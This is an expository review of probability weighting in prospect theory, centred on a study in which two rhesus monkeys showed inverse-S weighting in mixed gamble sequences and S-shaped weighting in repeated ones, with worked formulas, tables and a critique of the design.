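# Sequence Effects in Measured Probability Weighting and the Stability of Elicited Preferences

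## Decision weights and how they are measured

Probability weighting is the tendency of people and animals to treat a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is when they choose between risky options. Someone offered a 10% chance of a prize may choose as though the chance were nearer 19%, or nearer 3%. A stated probability's decision weight is its influence on a choice, as inferred from the choices made. Decision weights became a standard part of the economics and psychology of risk after 1979, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people choose rather than how they should.

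Measuring a decision weight takes many choices, which the subject has to make in some order. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and Schultz (2019) reported in *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys* that two monkeys reversed their pattern of weighting when the order changed. Understanding how this could happen requires knowing what a decision weight is and how much inference goes into measuring it.

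### From expected value to decision weight

The gamble those monkeys faced gave 0.5 ml of juice with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is the average amount of juice it would yield over many plays, 0.5 × p ml. This is 0.05 ml at p = 0.1 and 0.45 ml at p = 0.9. A chooser who went by expected value alone would take the gamble whenever the sure alternative was smaller than its expected value.

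The oldest correction to this rule replaces the amount of the prize, x, with its subjective value, or utility, u(x). If a monkey values the second quarter of a millilitre more than the first, u curves upwards and the monkey will take risks to get the full 0.5 ml. If it values the second quarter less, u flattens out and the monkey will tend to prefer safe amounts. In expected utility theory, for which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern provided axioms, the gamble is worth p × u(0.5), so its value is proportional to the probability p whatever the shape of u.

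Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, begins with an example of why expected utility theory is too strict, of a kind that goes back to Maurice Allais. A person might prefer $100,000 for sure to a coin toss for $300,000, yet prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. No utility function fits both choices. If receiving nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice requires u(100,000) to be more than half of u(300,000), and the second requires it to be less than half. Both pairs have the same prizes and the same ratio of probabilities, so the person must be giving the prizes weights that are not proportional to their probabilities.

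Prospect theory therefore puts a decision weight w(p) in the place of p, and the value of the gamble becomes

V = w(p)u(x).

The probability weighting function w maps each stated probability to its decision weight. It satisfies w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, so a sure amount s is worth u(s). Gambles with several prizes need a longer formula, but the rule for a single prize is enough for most of what follows.

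### Finding a certainty equivalent

Nobody can read V, u or w off a chooser directly. What an experimenter can find is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the gamble. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues showed each gamble on a screen next to a sure amount between 0 and 0.5 ml, and the monkey moved a joystick towards the one it wanted. For every gamble they used at least three different sure amounts, each offered at least four times. They then worked out how often the monkey had taken each sure amount and fitted a logistic curve to those shares, a smooth curve that climbs from 0 to 1:

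share of choices for the sure amount s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − c)/σ)).

The curve passes 50% where s equals c, the certainty equivalent, and σ sets how gradually the curve climbs. As an invented example, suppose the gamble offers an even chance of 0.5 ml or nothing, and a monkey takes the sure juice on 10% of trials at 0.20 ml, 50% at 0.30 ml and 90% at 0.40 ml. Its certainty equivalent is 0.30 ml, which is above the gamble's expected value of 0.25 ml, so the monkey is risk-seeking for this gamble. A certainty equivalent below 0.25 ml would make it risk-averse.

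The climb is gradual because choosers are inconsistent: the same monkey, offered the same pair twice, may choose differently. This choice noise needs a place in the theory, or a single lapse would refute it. A common solution is the softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing the gamble depends on how far its value V(G) exceeds the value V(S) of the sure amount:

probability of choosing the gamble = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V(G) − V(S)))).

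When the two options have equal value, the chooser picks each half the time. If the largest prize has a utility of 1 and λ is 10, the chooser takes the gamble 73% of the time when its advantage is 0.1 and 95% of the time when its advantage is 0.3. Choices are random at λ = 0, and as λ grows the chooser comes close to always taking the better option.

Studies of people often use quicker methods. In a price list, the subject compares one gamble with each of a column of sure amounts and marks which they prefer. The certainty equivalent then lies between the highest amount refused and the lowest accepted. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) used a list of seven amounts, then a second, finer list, and took the midpoint of the resulting range. In another method, the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak scheme, the subject states a selling price for the gamble and an offer is drawn at random. The subject sells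 the gamble if the offer is at least the stated price, and otherwise plays it. The scheme is meant to give the subject a reason to state their true price.

These methods do not always give the same results. Tversky and Kahneman note that the lowest prices at which people will sell a gamble are generally higher than the certainty equivalents derived from their choices. They describe an experiment in which Kachelmeier and Shehata asked students in Beijing for selling prices and paid some of them about three months' income in one session. Those students showed little risk aversion when the chance of winning was moderate or high, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's own subjects, who worked through price lists, were predominantly risk-averse at those chances. Both groups overvalued small chances. Part of a measured risk attitude can therefore come from the way the experimenter asked, apart from any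 effect of question order.

### Two shapes of weighting

With certainty equivalents for several probabilities, one can ask what curve w follows. A much-used candidate is the function that Prelec proposed,

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a),

where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is a number above zero that sets the curvature. To work it for p = 0.1 and *a* = 0.6: −ln 0.1 is 2.30, which raised to the power 0.6 is 1.65, and exp(−1.65) is 0.19. The 10% chance weighs nearly twice its stated value. The same steps for other probabilities, and for *a* = 1.5, give the following weights.

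| Stated probability p | w(p) with *a* = 0.6 | w(p) with *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.97 |

The middle column shows inverse-S-shaped weighting, in which small probabilities weigh more than their stated value and large ones less. The curve is steep at the ends and shallow between them. Going from no chance to a 10% chance adds 0.19 to the weight, and going from 90% to certainty adds 0.23, but going from 30% to 50%, a step twice as large, adds only 0.12. In *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, Tversky and Wakker (1995) say of the left-hand end of such a curve that an event has a greater impact when it turns impossibility into possibility. The right-hand column shows S-shaped weighting, in which small probabilities weigh less than their stated value and large ones more. A person with these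 weights nearly ignores unlikely outcomes, treats near-certainties as certain, and is most sensitive to changes in the middle of the range.

When *a* is 1, w(p) equals p and the chooser follows expected utility theory. For any *a*, the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at 1/e, or about 0.37, because −ln(1/e) is 1 and every power of 1 is 1. The slope there equals *a*. Adding a second parameter *b*, as in exp(−b(−ln p)^a), moves the crossing. The one-parameter curve cannot represent a chooser who underweights every probability, so fitting it forces that chooser into one of the two shapes.

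Prelec uses "s-shaped" for the curve that later authors, and the rest of this text, call inverse-S. He also keeps *a* below 1 in the one-parameter function, because one of the axioms he derived it from requires the pattern in Allais's example to appear at all probabilities, and a value above 1 reverses that pattern. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues did not limit *a* in this way, so their fits could take either shape.

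### Why utility and weighting must be estimated together

A certainty equivalent depends on both the utility function u and the weighting function w, so a single one cannot identify either. Suppose that a monkey values a 10% chance of 0.5 ml of juice as much as 0.096 ml for sure, almost twice the expected value. It may value juice in proportion to the amount and give the 10% chance a weight of 0.19, since 0.19 × 0.5 is about 0.096. Or it may give the 10% chance a weight of exactly 0.1 and have a curved utility function, u(x) = (x/0.5)^1.4, under which 0.096 ml has about a tenth of the utility of 0.5 ml.

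The two monkeys value gambles differently at other probabilities. If the first monkey's weights follow the Prelec curve with *a* = 0.6, it will value a 90% chance of the same prize at 0.39 ml, well under the expected value of 0.45 ml. The second will value it at 0.46 ml, slightly over. Curved utility makes the animal risk-seeking at every probability, whereas inverse-S weighting makes it risk-seeking for small chances and risk-averse for large ones. Researchers can therefore use joint estimation to distinguish the two from choices over a series of gambles. They write utility as (x/0.5)^ρ and weighting as the Prelec function, and feed both into the softmax rule. A computer then searches for the values of ρ, *a* and λ that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

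Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choices with known parameters. They varied *a* from 0.33 to 3 with utility held fixed, then ρ from 0.2 to 3 with weighting held fixed, and in both cases the search recovered the right curves without bias. This is good evidence that the method works on a chooser who obeys the model, but it cannot show that a monkey does. Separating utility from weighting also depends on the assumed formulas. When every gamble has the same prize, as here, any weighting function can be paired with some utility function that reproduces the certainty equivalents exactly. Restricting u to power functions and w to Prelec curves, together with the softmax assumption about noise, rules out the odd pairings.

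Comparing gambles with each other avoids part of this problem. In another of Prelec's examples, a person is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a one-half chance of $30,000, and also between a one-half chance of $10,000 and a one-sixth chance of $30,000. The first indifference means that u(10,000) is w(1/2) times u(30,000). Substituting this into the second cancels the utilities and leaves w(1/6) = w(1/2) × w(1/2), whatever the shape of u. Under expected utility, the person would have named a one-quarter chance instead of one-sixth. On the Prelec curve, the two answers imply that *a* is about 0.73.

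van de Kuilen and Wakker (2011), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes Toward Risk and Ambiguity*, built a complete measurement on this kind of cancellation, with no assumed formula for u or w. They first looked for three amounts of money equally spaced in utility. Starting from €60, they found the amount x₁ at which a subject was indifferent between two gambles: a 25% chance of x₁ with €30 otherwise, and a 25% chance of €60 with €40 otherwise. Then they repeated the step with x₁ in place of €60 to find x₂. Each step up had to make up for the same loss of €10 on the other branch, so the two steps were equal in utility. Next they asked what chance of x₂, with €60 otherwise, was as good as x₁ for sure. Since x₁ lies halfway between the other two in utility, that chance has a decision weight of exactly one half. Repeating the trick between 0 and that chance gives the probability whose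 weight is one quarter, and so on.

### What people's choices show

Inverse-S weighting is common when people choose between gambles with stated probabilities. In Tversky and Kahneman's study of 25 graduate students, the median subject valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. They fitted their own weighting formula together with a slightly curved utility function (an exponent of 0.88). The median weighting parameter was 0.61, which puts w(0.1) at 0.19 and w(0.9) at 0.71. Twenty-two of the 25 students showed the opposite risk attitudes for losses, taking risks to escape a likely loss and paying to avoid an unlikely one.

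A sizeable minority of people choose differently. *Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Fehr-Duda and Epper, 2010) used a statistical model to sort subjects from two Swiss data sets and one Chinese data set into types. Roughly 80% of the subjects departed significantly from linear weighting, while the remaining 20% weighted probabilities almost linearly and in effect maximised expected value. The midweight method, which could have picked up any shape, did not produce an inverse S in the 64 students whom van de Kuilen and Wakker analysed. Utility was close to linear and the median curve lay mostly below the diagonal, so the typical subject underweighted most probabilities, including small ones. It is hard to tell from these studies alone whether the difference comes from the subjects, the stakes or the method. Van de Kuilen and Wakker also ran a small test of order, in which some subjects answered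 the questions about low weights first and others the questions about high weights. The resulting weights did not differ. Both groups still worked through one end of the scale and then the other, so the test does not cover sequences in which quite different gambles alternate from one trial to the next.

*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) points out that formulas such as Prelec's describe the shape of w without explaining where it comes from. To estimate *a*, the researcher pools choices that the subject made minutes or hours apart and assumes that u, w and the amount of noise were the same for all of them. If one trial shifts the choice on the next, the model has no term for the shift, so it is attributed to whichever parameter can best reproduce it. A shift that favours gambles at low probabilities and disfavours them at high ones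 will look like a change in *a*, whatever its cause. Earlier trials are part of the context of a choice, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the shortcuts people use in choosing depend on that context and on the method of elicitation. They also suspected that decision weights vary with the wording of the gambles and with the number and spacing of the outcomes.

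## The monkey experiment on mixed and repeated gambles

Measuring a weighting curve twice, with the same gambles in two different orders, can show whether earlier trials change the curve's shape. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues did this with two male rhesus macaques, Monkey A and Monkey B. The only planned difference between the two measurements was the number of different gambles in each block of trials.

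### The task

Monkeys cannot read percentages, so the experimenters showed probabilities as bars. Each option on the screen was a frame of two vertical lines containing one or two horizontal bars. A bar's vertical position showed an amount of juice, from 0 to 0.5 ml, and its width showed the probability of receiving that amount. A single bar touching both sides of the frame represented a sure amount. A gamble had two narrower bars, one at 0.5 ml and one at 0 ml. On every trial the computer shifted the bars sideways at random so that the monkeys could not rely on where a bar ended.

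The animals learned this code over more than 10,000 trials in which they had to select the only option shown to receive its outcome. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues put the number at more than 5,000 in the accepted manuscript. In the choice trials that followed, the monkey received the outcome as soon as it picked an option. The chosen option stayed in view for another second, and the next trial began after a blank screen of 1 to 1.5 seconds. The bars described the probabilities, but the animals also kept experiencing them through outcomes delivered a few seconds apart throughout the choice trials.

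The experiment used nine gambles, with probabilities of winning from 0.1 to 0.9. In a mixed sequence, the gambles appeared in random order. In a repeated sequence, the monkey chose between the same gamble and various sure amounts until the experimenters had enough choices to estimate the gamble's certainty equivalent, then moved on to a different gamble. The pictures and timing were the same in both. Monkey A did 34 mixed and 22 repeated sessions, averaging about 173 trials per session. Monkey B did 28 mixed and 31 repeated sessions, with about 415 trials per session.

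Both monkeys clearly used the bars to choose. They took the gamble more often as its expected value rose and less often as the sure amount rose, and both somewhat preferred higher variance. Monkey A also favoured one side of the screen, but this had little effect on the results because each pair of options appeared equally often in both left-right arrangements.

### The certainty equivalents cross over

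For gambles with a low probability of winning, both monkeys had higher certainty equivalents in mixed sequences than in repeated ones. The difference shrank as the probability rose and then reversed, so gambles with a high probability of winning had lower certainty equivalents in mixed sequences.

The experimenters tested this with an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in certainty equivalents into parts due to the gamble's probability, the type of sequence, and their interaction, which is the extent to which the effect of the sequence depends on the probability. The interaction was strong in both animals (F = 7.73 in Monkey A and 12.56 in Monkey B, with p below 10⁻⁸ in each). Sequence also had an overall effect, but the interaction is more informative, because if repetition merely made gambles more or less attractive, all nine certainty equivalents would have moved in the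 same direction.

A change in the curvature of utility would also have moved them all the same way, at least if utility is a power function. Setting the utility of the sure amount equal to the value of the gamble gives a certainty equivalent of

c = 0.5 × w(p)^(1/ρ) ml,

where ρ is the exponent of the utility function. Raising ρ while w stays the same pushes every c up, and lowering it pushes every c down. For some to rise and others to fall, w itself has to change.

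The fitted models show the same pattern. In both animals, the Prelec parameter *a* was below 1 in mixed sequences, which gives an inverse-S weighting curve, and above 1 in repeated ones, which gives an S-shaped curve. The other two fitted parameters, the utility exponent ρ and the noise parameter λ, differed significantly between the conditions in only one animal, and by less than *a* did. Utility was convex in both monkeys, except in Monkey B's repeated sessions, where it was about linear.

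One sentence in the published article's results mistakenly puts *a* above 1 in the mixed condition and below 1 in the repeated one. Under the formula that Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues print in the accepted manuscript, inverse-S weighting requires an *a* below 1. The article's own definition of the model and the caption to its parameter estimates agree with the formula.

The experimenters compared four weighting formulas and chose the one-parameter Prelec curve, although a two-parameter version did marginally better on a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They preferred the simpler curve because its predicted certainty equivalents were marginally closer to the measured ones and because it is easier to interpret. However, a single parameter allows only a small range of shapes. In the mixed condition, the measured certainty equivalents followed a concave pattern, with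 those for low-probability gambles well above the gambles' expected values, and the closest shape this curve can take is an inverse S.

### Whether the monkeys ignored the gamble

In a repeated sequence, the gamble stays the same for dozens of trials, so a monkey could stop attending to it and choose by the sure amount alone, accepting large amounts and refusing small ones. Its choices would then be poor evidence of how it weights probability.

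Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues checked for this by adding a parameter that let one option influence the choice more than the other, with 0.5 meaning equal influence. In the repeated sessions, the parameter did not differ significantly from 0.5 for either Monkey A (p = 0.057) or Monkey B (p = 0.22), though a few more sessions might have made the difference significant for Monkey A. They also looked at response times, since a monkey that ignores half of the display should respond faster. Monkey A was equally fast in both conditions, and Monkey B was about 30 milliseconds slower in the repeated one.

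These checks make it unlikely that the animals ignored the gamble altogether. They are weaker evidence against a subtler habit, in which the monkey works out early in a block what the gamble is worth and then compares each sure amount with that remembered value. The gamble would still fully influence the choices, so the added parameter would stay at 0.5. This habit would also be a sequence effect, but a different one from a change in how the animal perceives or weighs a probability.

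### The Marschak–Machina triangle

The argument from the crossover depended on utility being a power function. With only one prize on offer, two more unusual utility functions could have reproduced both sets of certainty equivalents. To separate weighting from utility without assuming a power function, the experimenters used the Marschak–Machina triangle, economists' diagram for comparing theories of risky choice.

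Each point in the triangle is a gamble over three fixed amounts, here 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml. The horizontal coordinate is the probability p₁ of getting nothing, and the vertical coordinate is the probability p₃ of getting 0.5 ml. The probability of getting 0.25 ml is p₂ = 1 − p₁ − p₃. The lower left corner is 0.25 ml for sure, the top corner is 0.5 ml for sure, and the lower right corner is nothing for sure. The gambles from the main experiment, which paid 0.5 ml or nothing, lie on the hypotenuse. Gambles improve towards the upper left.

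An indifference line joins gambles that the chooser values equally. Let the utilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml be 0, *h* and 1. In expected utility theory, a gamble is then worth p₂h + p₃, which equals h − p₁h + p₃(1 − h). If p₁ goes up by some amount, p₃ has to go up by h/(1 − h) times that amount to keep the value constant. This ratio is the slope of the indifference line, and it is the same everywhere in the triangle, so all the lines are parallel. The utility function affects the slope only through *h*, so changing its shape can change the slope the lines share but cannot make them non-parallel.

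Probability weighting can change the slope of a line between equally good gambles. In the version of prospect theory used here, a gamble with two possible amounts gives the larger amount, which has probability p, a weight of w(p) and the smaller amount a weight of 1 − w(p). With S-shaped weighting (*a* = 1.5) and a straight utility function, a 20% chance of 0.25 ml has a weight of 0.13 and a value of 0.065, the same value as a 14% chance of 0.5 ml. The line between these two gambles rises by 0.141 as it runs 0.059 to the right, so its slope is 2.4. The table gives this and other slopes, calculated the same way, for lines from the gamble in the first column to the equally good gamble on the hypotenuse. "Straight" means h = 0.5 and "convex" means h = 0.25.

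| Starting gamble | Inverse S (*a* = 0.6), straight | Inverse S, convex | S (*a* = 1.5), straight | S, convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of 0.25 ml, otherwise nothing | 0.24 | 0.03 | 2.42 | 1.06 |
| 0.25 ml for sure | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 80% chance of 0.5 ml, otherwise 0.25 ml | 2.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Under inverse-S weighting, the lines become steeper as the gambles improve down the table, which is called fanning out. Under S-shaped weighting they become flatter, which is called fanning in. Convex utility makes every line flatter but doesn't change the direction of the fan. Without weighting, all the values in a column would be the same, 1 for linear utility and 0.33 for convex utility. The direction of the fan therefore isolates the effect of weighting, because if only a monkey's utility changed between conditions, the slopes of the lines would change but they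 would still fan in the same direction.

### A difference that outlasted the sequence

Monkey A did the triangle test at the end of its daily sessions. The test used eight fixed gambles, four on each of the triangle's two perpendicular sides. For each one, the experimenters found the gamble on the hypotenuse that the monkey liked equally well. The test offered no sure amounts, and the fixed gambles had not been used to measure the certainty equivalents. It therefore checked whether the parameters fitted to the earlier choices could predict a new kind of choice.

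After repeated sequences, the lines clearly fanned in, as S-shaped weighting requires. (One sentence in the article describes them as fanning out, which contradicts its figures and the rest of its text.) After mixed sequences, the model predicted only a slight fanning out because the inverse S it had found was weak. The measured lines showed no significant fan in either direction. The eight indifference points moved between the conditions roughly as predicted, with a correlation of 0.78 between predicted and measured shifts. The test confirms that weighting differed between the conditions and was S-shaped after repetition, but it doesn't separately support the inverse S.

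The triangle gambles always alternated at random, whether the certainty-equivalent trials before them had been mixed or repeated. If only the current sequence mattered, the two sets of triangle trials should have given the same lines. They gave different lines, so the difference persisted after the sequence thought to cause it had ended. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues take this as a sign that outcomes gradually change the value the animal attaches to a given bar, and they fitted a simple model of such updating. If sequence effects last in this way, shuffling the trials of the test itself may not remove them.

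### What the design leaves open

The testing schedule allows another explanation for this persistence. The experimenters ran each condition over a series of consecutive days rather than alternating them daily, and the article neither states which came first nor mentions a return to the first condition after the second. If an animal's probability weighting drifted over the weeks for any reason, the drift would produce different curves in the two conditions and a matching difference in the triangle trials done on the same days.

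Experience is one plausible reason for drift. People tend to choose as though they overweight rare outcomes when someone describes the probabilities to them, and underweight them when they have learned the probabilities by sampling. If the mixed sessions came first, each monkey had seen the results of thousands more gambles by the time the repeated sessions began, and that alone might move the curve from an inverse S towards an S. If the repeated sessions came first, experience would predict the opposite change, and the paper's own explanation looks better. Switching each monkey back and forth between the conditions would separate the two explanations.

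The authors use the same human finding differently. They note that studies of learning by experience usually have people sample the same option many times in a row, much like a repeated sequence, whereas studies with described gambles tend to shuffle them. Part of the gap between description and experience might therefore be a sequence effect. The idea is attractive because the curves differed between their two conditions even though the bars were identical, but they did not compare the two kinds of task directly.

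The experiment also used only two monkeys. The very small p-values were calculated by treating each session as a separate observation, so they show that the difference was reliable within Monkey A and within Monkey B over those weeks, but not how common it is among monkeys. Neighbouring sessions of one animal are also likely to resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the condition, which makes the effective number of observations smaller than 56 or 59. However, the reversal was large and went in the same direction in both animals. In a multivariate test of the three parameters, the type of sequence accounted for 59% of the variation between sessions in Monkey A and 69% in Monkey B.

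The fitting procedure also had to estimate utility, weighting and noise afresh from each session's data. The degrees of freedom in the analysis of variance imply about 255 certainty equivalents for Monkey A, or between four and five gambles per session, and about 355 for Monkey B, or about six per session. The experimenters had validated the procedure on simulated sessions of 594 choices covering all nine gambles, so the average real session had considerably less data than the simulations that gave such clean results. Having less data makes the daily estimates noisier without favouring either shape. It would bias them only if the two conditions tended to cover different gambles.

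Changes in thirst during a session could also have affected the comparison between mixed and repeated gambles. *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys* (2019) used a different method, inferring the value of a single uncertain reward from how willingly three monkeys worked for it, and found that all three became more tolerant of risk as they drank their fill. A mixed sequence presents every gamble both when the monkey is thirsty and when it is sated, but a repeated sequence presents each gamble in only one part of the day. The article on the mixed and repeated gambles does not describe how the order of the blocks was chosen. If the order varied from day to day, the effect of thirst will have averaged out. If the high-probability gambles tended to come late, the monkeys' greater tolerance of risk would have raised the certainty equivalents of those gambles only in the repeated condition.

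### Other weighting curves from monkeys

If the mixed order produces an inverse S, other experiments that shuffle their gambles should find one too. *Economic Choices Reveal Probability Distortion in Macaque Monkeys* (Stauffer, Lak and colleagues, 2015) fits this prediction. It used gambles for 0.5 ml or nothing with two monkeys, varied the probabilities pseudorandomly, and found inverse-S weighting. Schultz was also an author of this study, and the mixed condition of the 2019 experiment nearly repeats it.

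Results from another laboratory fit less well. In *On the flexibility of basic risk attitudes in monkeys*, Farashahi, Azab and colleagues (2018) analysed some 175,000 choices by three macaques in two tasks. The gambles in both tasks also changed at random from trial to trial, but neither task gave a consistent inverse S. In one, the animals chose between coloured bars that offered juice or nothing, with probabilities from 0 to 100%. Their weighting was S-shaped, with a median *a* of 1.57. In the other, they won and lost tokens, and six tokens bought a drink. The median *a* was 1.14, and adding a weighting function hardly improved the fit. Two of the monkeys did both tasks and each showed this difference between tasks, so it cannot come from comparing different animals.

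Farashahi and colleagues also checked how much such estimates depend on the rest of the model by adding a mechanism that makes the gamble with the larger prize count for more in the comparison. In the juice task, this lowered the utility exponent from 2.95 to 1.74, which implies much weaker risk-seeking, but barely changed the weighting parameter (1.57 without the mechanism and 1.55 with it). For these data, at least, the shape of the weighting curve was more stable than the utility exponent.

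The most awkward comparison comes from the laboratory that ran the 2019 experiment. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) tested three monkeys on gambles from across the Marschak–Machina triangle, alternating the pairs pseudorandomly. They fitted Prelec's two-parameter function, and the estimated *a* was above 1 in every animal. The second parameter, *b*, also greatly affects the curves. Putting the reported values into the formula gives the following weights.

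| Animal in the 2022 study | *a* | *b* | w(0.1) | w(0.5) | w(0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey A | 1.86 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Monkey B | 1.31 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Monkey C | 1.37 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

Monkey B's weighting curve is an ordinary S. Monkey A's curve is S-shaped only at the very lowest probabilities. Over nearly all of the range, the monkey overweights probabilities, as if a 50% chance were an 80% chance. This explains how the authors can call the fitted curves S-shaped but also say that the results confirm the mostly concave weighting they found in 2021. A one-parameter curve would have hidden this difference between the monkeys.

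The 2022 choices are evidence against inverse-S weighting, even without a fitted curve. In one set of tests, the experimenters started with a choice between a sure 0.25 ml and a three-outcome gamble, then moved the same amount of probability from 0.25 ml to nothing in both options. Under expected utility, this should not change the preference. The preference shifted significantly in 22 of 54 tests, and in 17 of those 22 the shift was in the opposite direction to the one in Allais's example. Inverse-S weighting is the usual explanation for Allais's pattern.

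Random alternation is thus not enough to produce an inverse S. The 2022 study differed from the mixed condition of 2019 in several ways, including three-outcome gambles, finer probability steps and a more flexible weighting function, and Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues list such features as possible causes of the different result. Experience is another possible cause, since two of the three animals had worked with the 2019 stimuli and set-up before, and all three did tens of thousands of trials over several months. The third animal was new to the task and still had an *a* above 1, which suggests that a history with repeated sequences is not needed for this result.

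Studies also differ in other ways. In *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses* (2019), rhesus monkeys distorted probabilities moderately for gains and strongly for losses. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that tiny stakes, gambles repeated at short intervals and probabilities learned through experience can each make a monkey seek risk, and that such features can outweigh any basic attitude to risk the animal has. All of these features were present in both conditions of the 2019 experiment, so they may explain its mostly convex utility functions but not a difference between the two sequences.

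These other studies count against a simple rule that mixed sequences produce one curve shape and repeated sequences the other. But none of them gave the same animals the same gambles in both kinds of sequence, so the evidence for the narrower claim, that changing the order can change the curve, comes from the two monkeys in the 2019 experiment.

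## Effects of earlier wins and losses

In the 2019 experiment, a monkey that gambled got either 0.5 ml of juice or nothing, then chose again a few seconds later. The outcome might make the animal briefly more or less willing to gamble, or teach it something lasting about what a bar of a given width is worth. A brief reaction depends on the previous trial, which differs systematically between mixed and repeated sequences. Both kinds of sequence provide plenty of total feedback, which is the main influence on lasting learning.

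### Reactions to the last outcome

Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues found that both monkeys were more likely to gamble again after a win (t = 10.75 for Monkey A and 8.32 for Monkey B). They used a logistic regression on the trials that came straight after a chosen gamble to estimate how the odds of gambling changed with the expected value of the gamble on offer, the sure amount, the side of the screen and whether the previous gamble had won.

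The effect of the previous outcome was reliable but did little to improve predictions of choices. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) combines a model's fit with a penalty for each parameter, and lower scores are better. For Monkey A, the regression scored 82.3 with the previous outcome and 84.2 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. For Monkey B, the scores were 215.8 and 221.4, a significant difference.

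In another regression, the experimenters replaced the last outcome with the expected values of the previous eight gambles. In mixed sequences, at least one of these values affected the current choice, and a better earlier gamble made both monkeys more likely to gamble. Good gambles have wide bars and also yield juice more often, so these analyses do not show whether the juice or the sight of a promising gamble had the effect. Comparing choices after wins and losses on the same gamble would separate the two, because the computer determines the outcome at random after the monkey chooses.

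Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues then fitted utility and weighting separately to trials after wins and trials after losses. In both animals, utility was more convex after a win, so gambles became more attractive in general. The weighting curves did not differ consistently. After either outcome, they had an inverse-S shape in mixed sequences and an S shape in repeated ones.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that winning changes how much a monkey enjoys juice. With Prelec's two-parameter function and power utility, the certainty equivalent c satisfies

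−ln(c/0.5) = (b/ρ)(−ln p)^a.

The weighting parameter *b* and the utility exponent ρ affect certainty equivalents only through their ratio, so doubling ρ has the same effect as halving *b*, which gives every probability more weight. The model in the 2019 study fixes *b* at 1, so a general rise in the appeal of gambles shows up mostly in ρ. A model in which the monkey became more optimistic about all probabilities after a win would fit the data almost equally well. This ambiguity does not affect *a*, which sets the shape of the weighting function.

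### A model that updates the gamble's value

A small reaction of this kind might still produce the whole difference between the two conditions, because the two sequences arrange wins and losses differently. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues explored this with a model that has no curved utility and no probability weighting. A sure amount is worth its size in millilitres, and a gamble starts at its expected value. The previous outcome then changes the gamble's value V(G) by a fixed amount η:

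V(G) becomes V(G) + η after a win and V(G) − η after a loss.

Nothing changes if the monkey took the sure amount on the previous trial. The value then enters the softmax rule as before. The best estimate of η was 0.0045 ml for Monkey A and 0.0041 ml for Monkey B. Both estimates were reliably above zero and less than 1% of the prize.

The experimenters used these average values to simulate sessions, once with mixed sequences and once with repeated ones. The simulated certainty equivalents differed between the two conditions in much the same way as the real ones. The updating model can describe this difference with one set of parameters, while prospect theory needs two.

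However, the updating model describes the individual choices less well than prospect theory does. Its average BIC was 160.7 for Monkey A and 419.8 for Monkey B, compared with 137.5 and 392.7 for prospect theory. It has one fewer parameter, which should have given it an advantage of five or six points at these numbers of trials. It may fit worse partly because it assumes linear utility, while the monkeys' utility was mostly convex. A fairer way to test the explanation would be to add η to the prospect theory model and check whether *a* still differed between the conditions, but the article does not report such a test.

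### Whether updating can reverse the curve

The model's equation has V(G) on both sides without trial numbers, so it can be read in two ways, and whether the model can explain the reversal depends on which is correct. The V(G) on the right could always be the gamble's expected value, in which case each outcome affects only one trial. It could instead be the gamble's value after the previous trial, in which case the effects of outcomes accumulate. The article calls the expected values "starting values", which suggests the second reading.

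Suppose first that each outcome matters for one trial only. In a repeated sequence, the previous gamble was the same as the current one, so it won with probability p and lost with probability 1 − p. After a chosen gamble, the average change is

ηp − η(1 − p) = 0.0045(2p − 1) ml

for Monkey A. This lowers poor gambles and raises good ones, as S-shaped weighting does. In a mixed sequence, the last outcome came from a gamble that has nothing to do with the current one, so the average change is the same for all nine gambles. The table gives the changes in millilitres. The mixed column assumes that the sure amounts are evenly spread and that the monkey chooses roughly by expected value. It then takes good gambles more often than poor ones and wins 63% of those it takes.

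| Probability of winning | Expected value | Average change after one chosen gamble, repeated | Average change after one chosen gamble, mixed | Sum over 20 chosen gambles, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.0036 | +0.0012 | −0.072 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.0018 | +0.0012 | −0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | +0.0012 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | +0.0018 | +0.0012 | +0.036 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.0036 | +0.0012 | +0.072 |

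Raising every gamble by the same amount does not produce an inverse-S shape. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues argue that the shape would arise because, in a mixed sequence, a high-probability gamble usually follows a worse one and a low-probability gamble usually follows a better one. They are right about the order, but their rule does not compare the previous outcome with the current gamble. The chance that the previous gamble was won is practically the same before a 10% gamble as before a 90% one.

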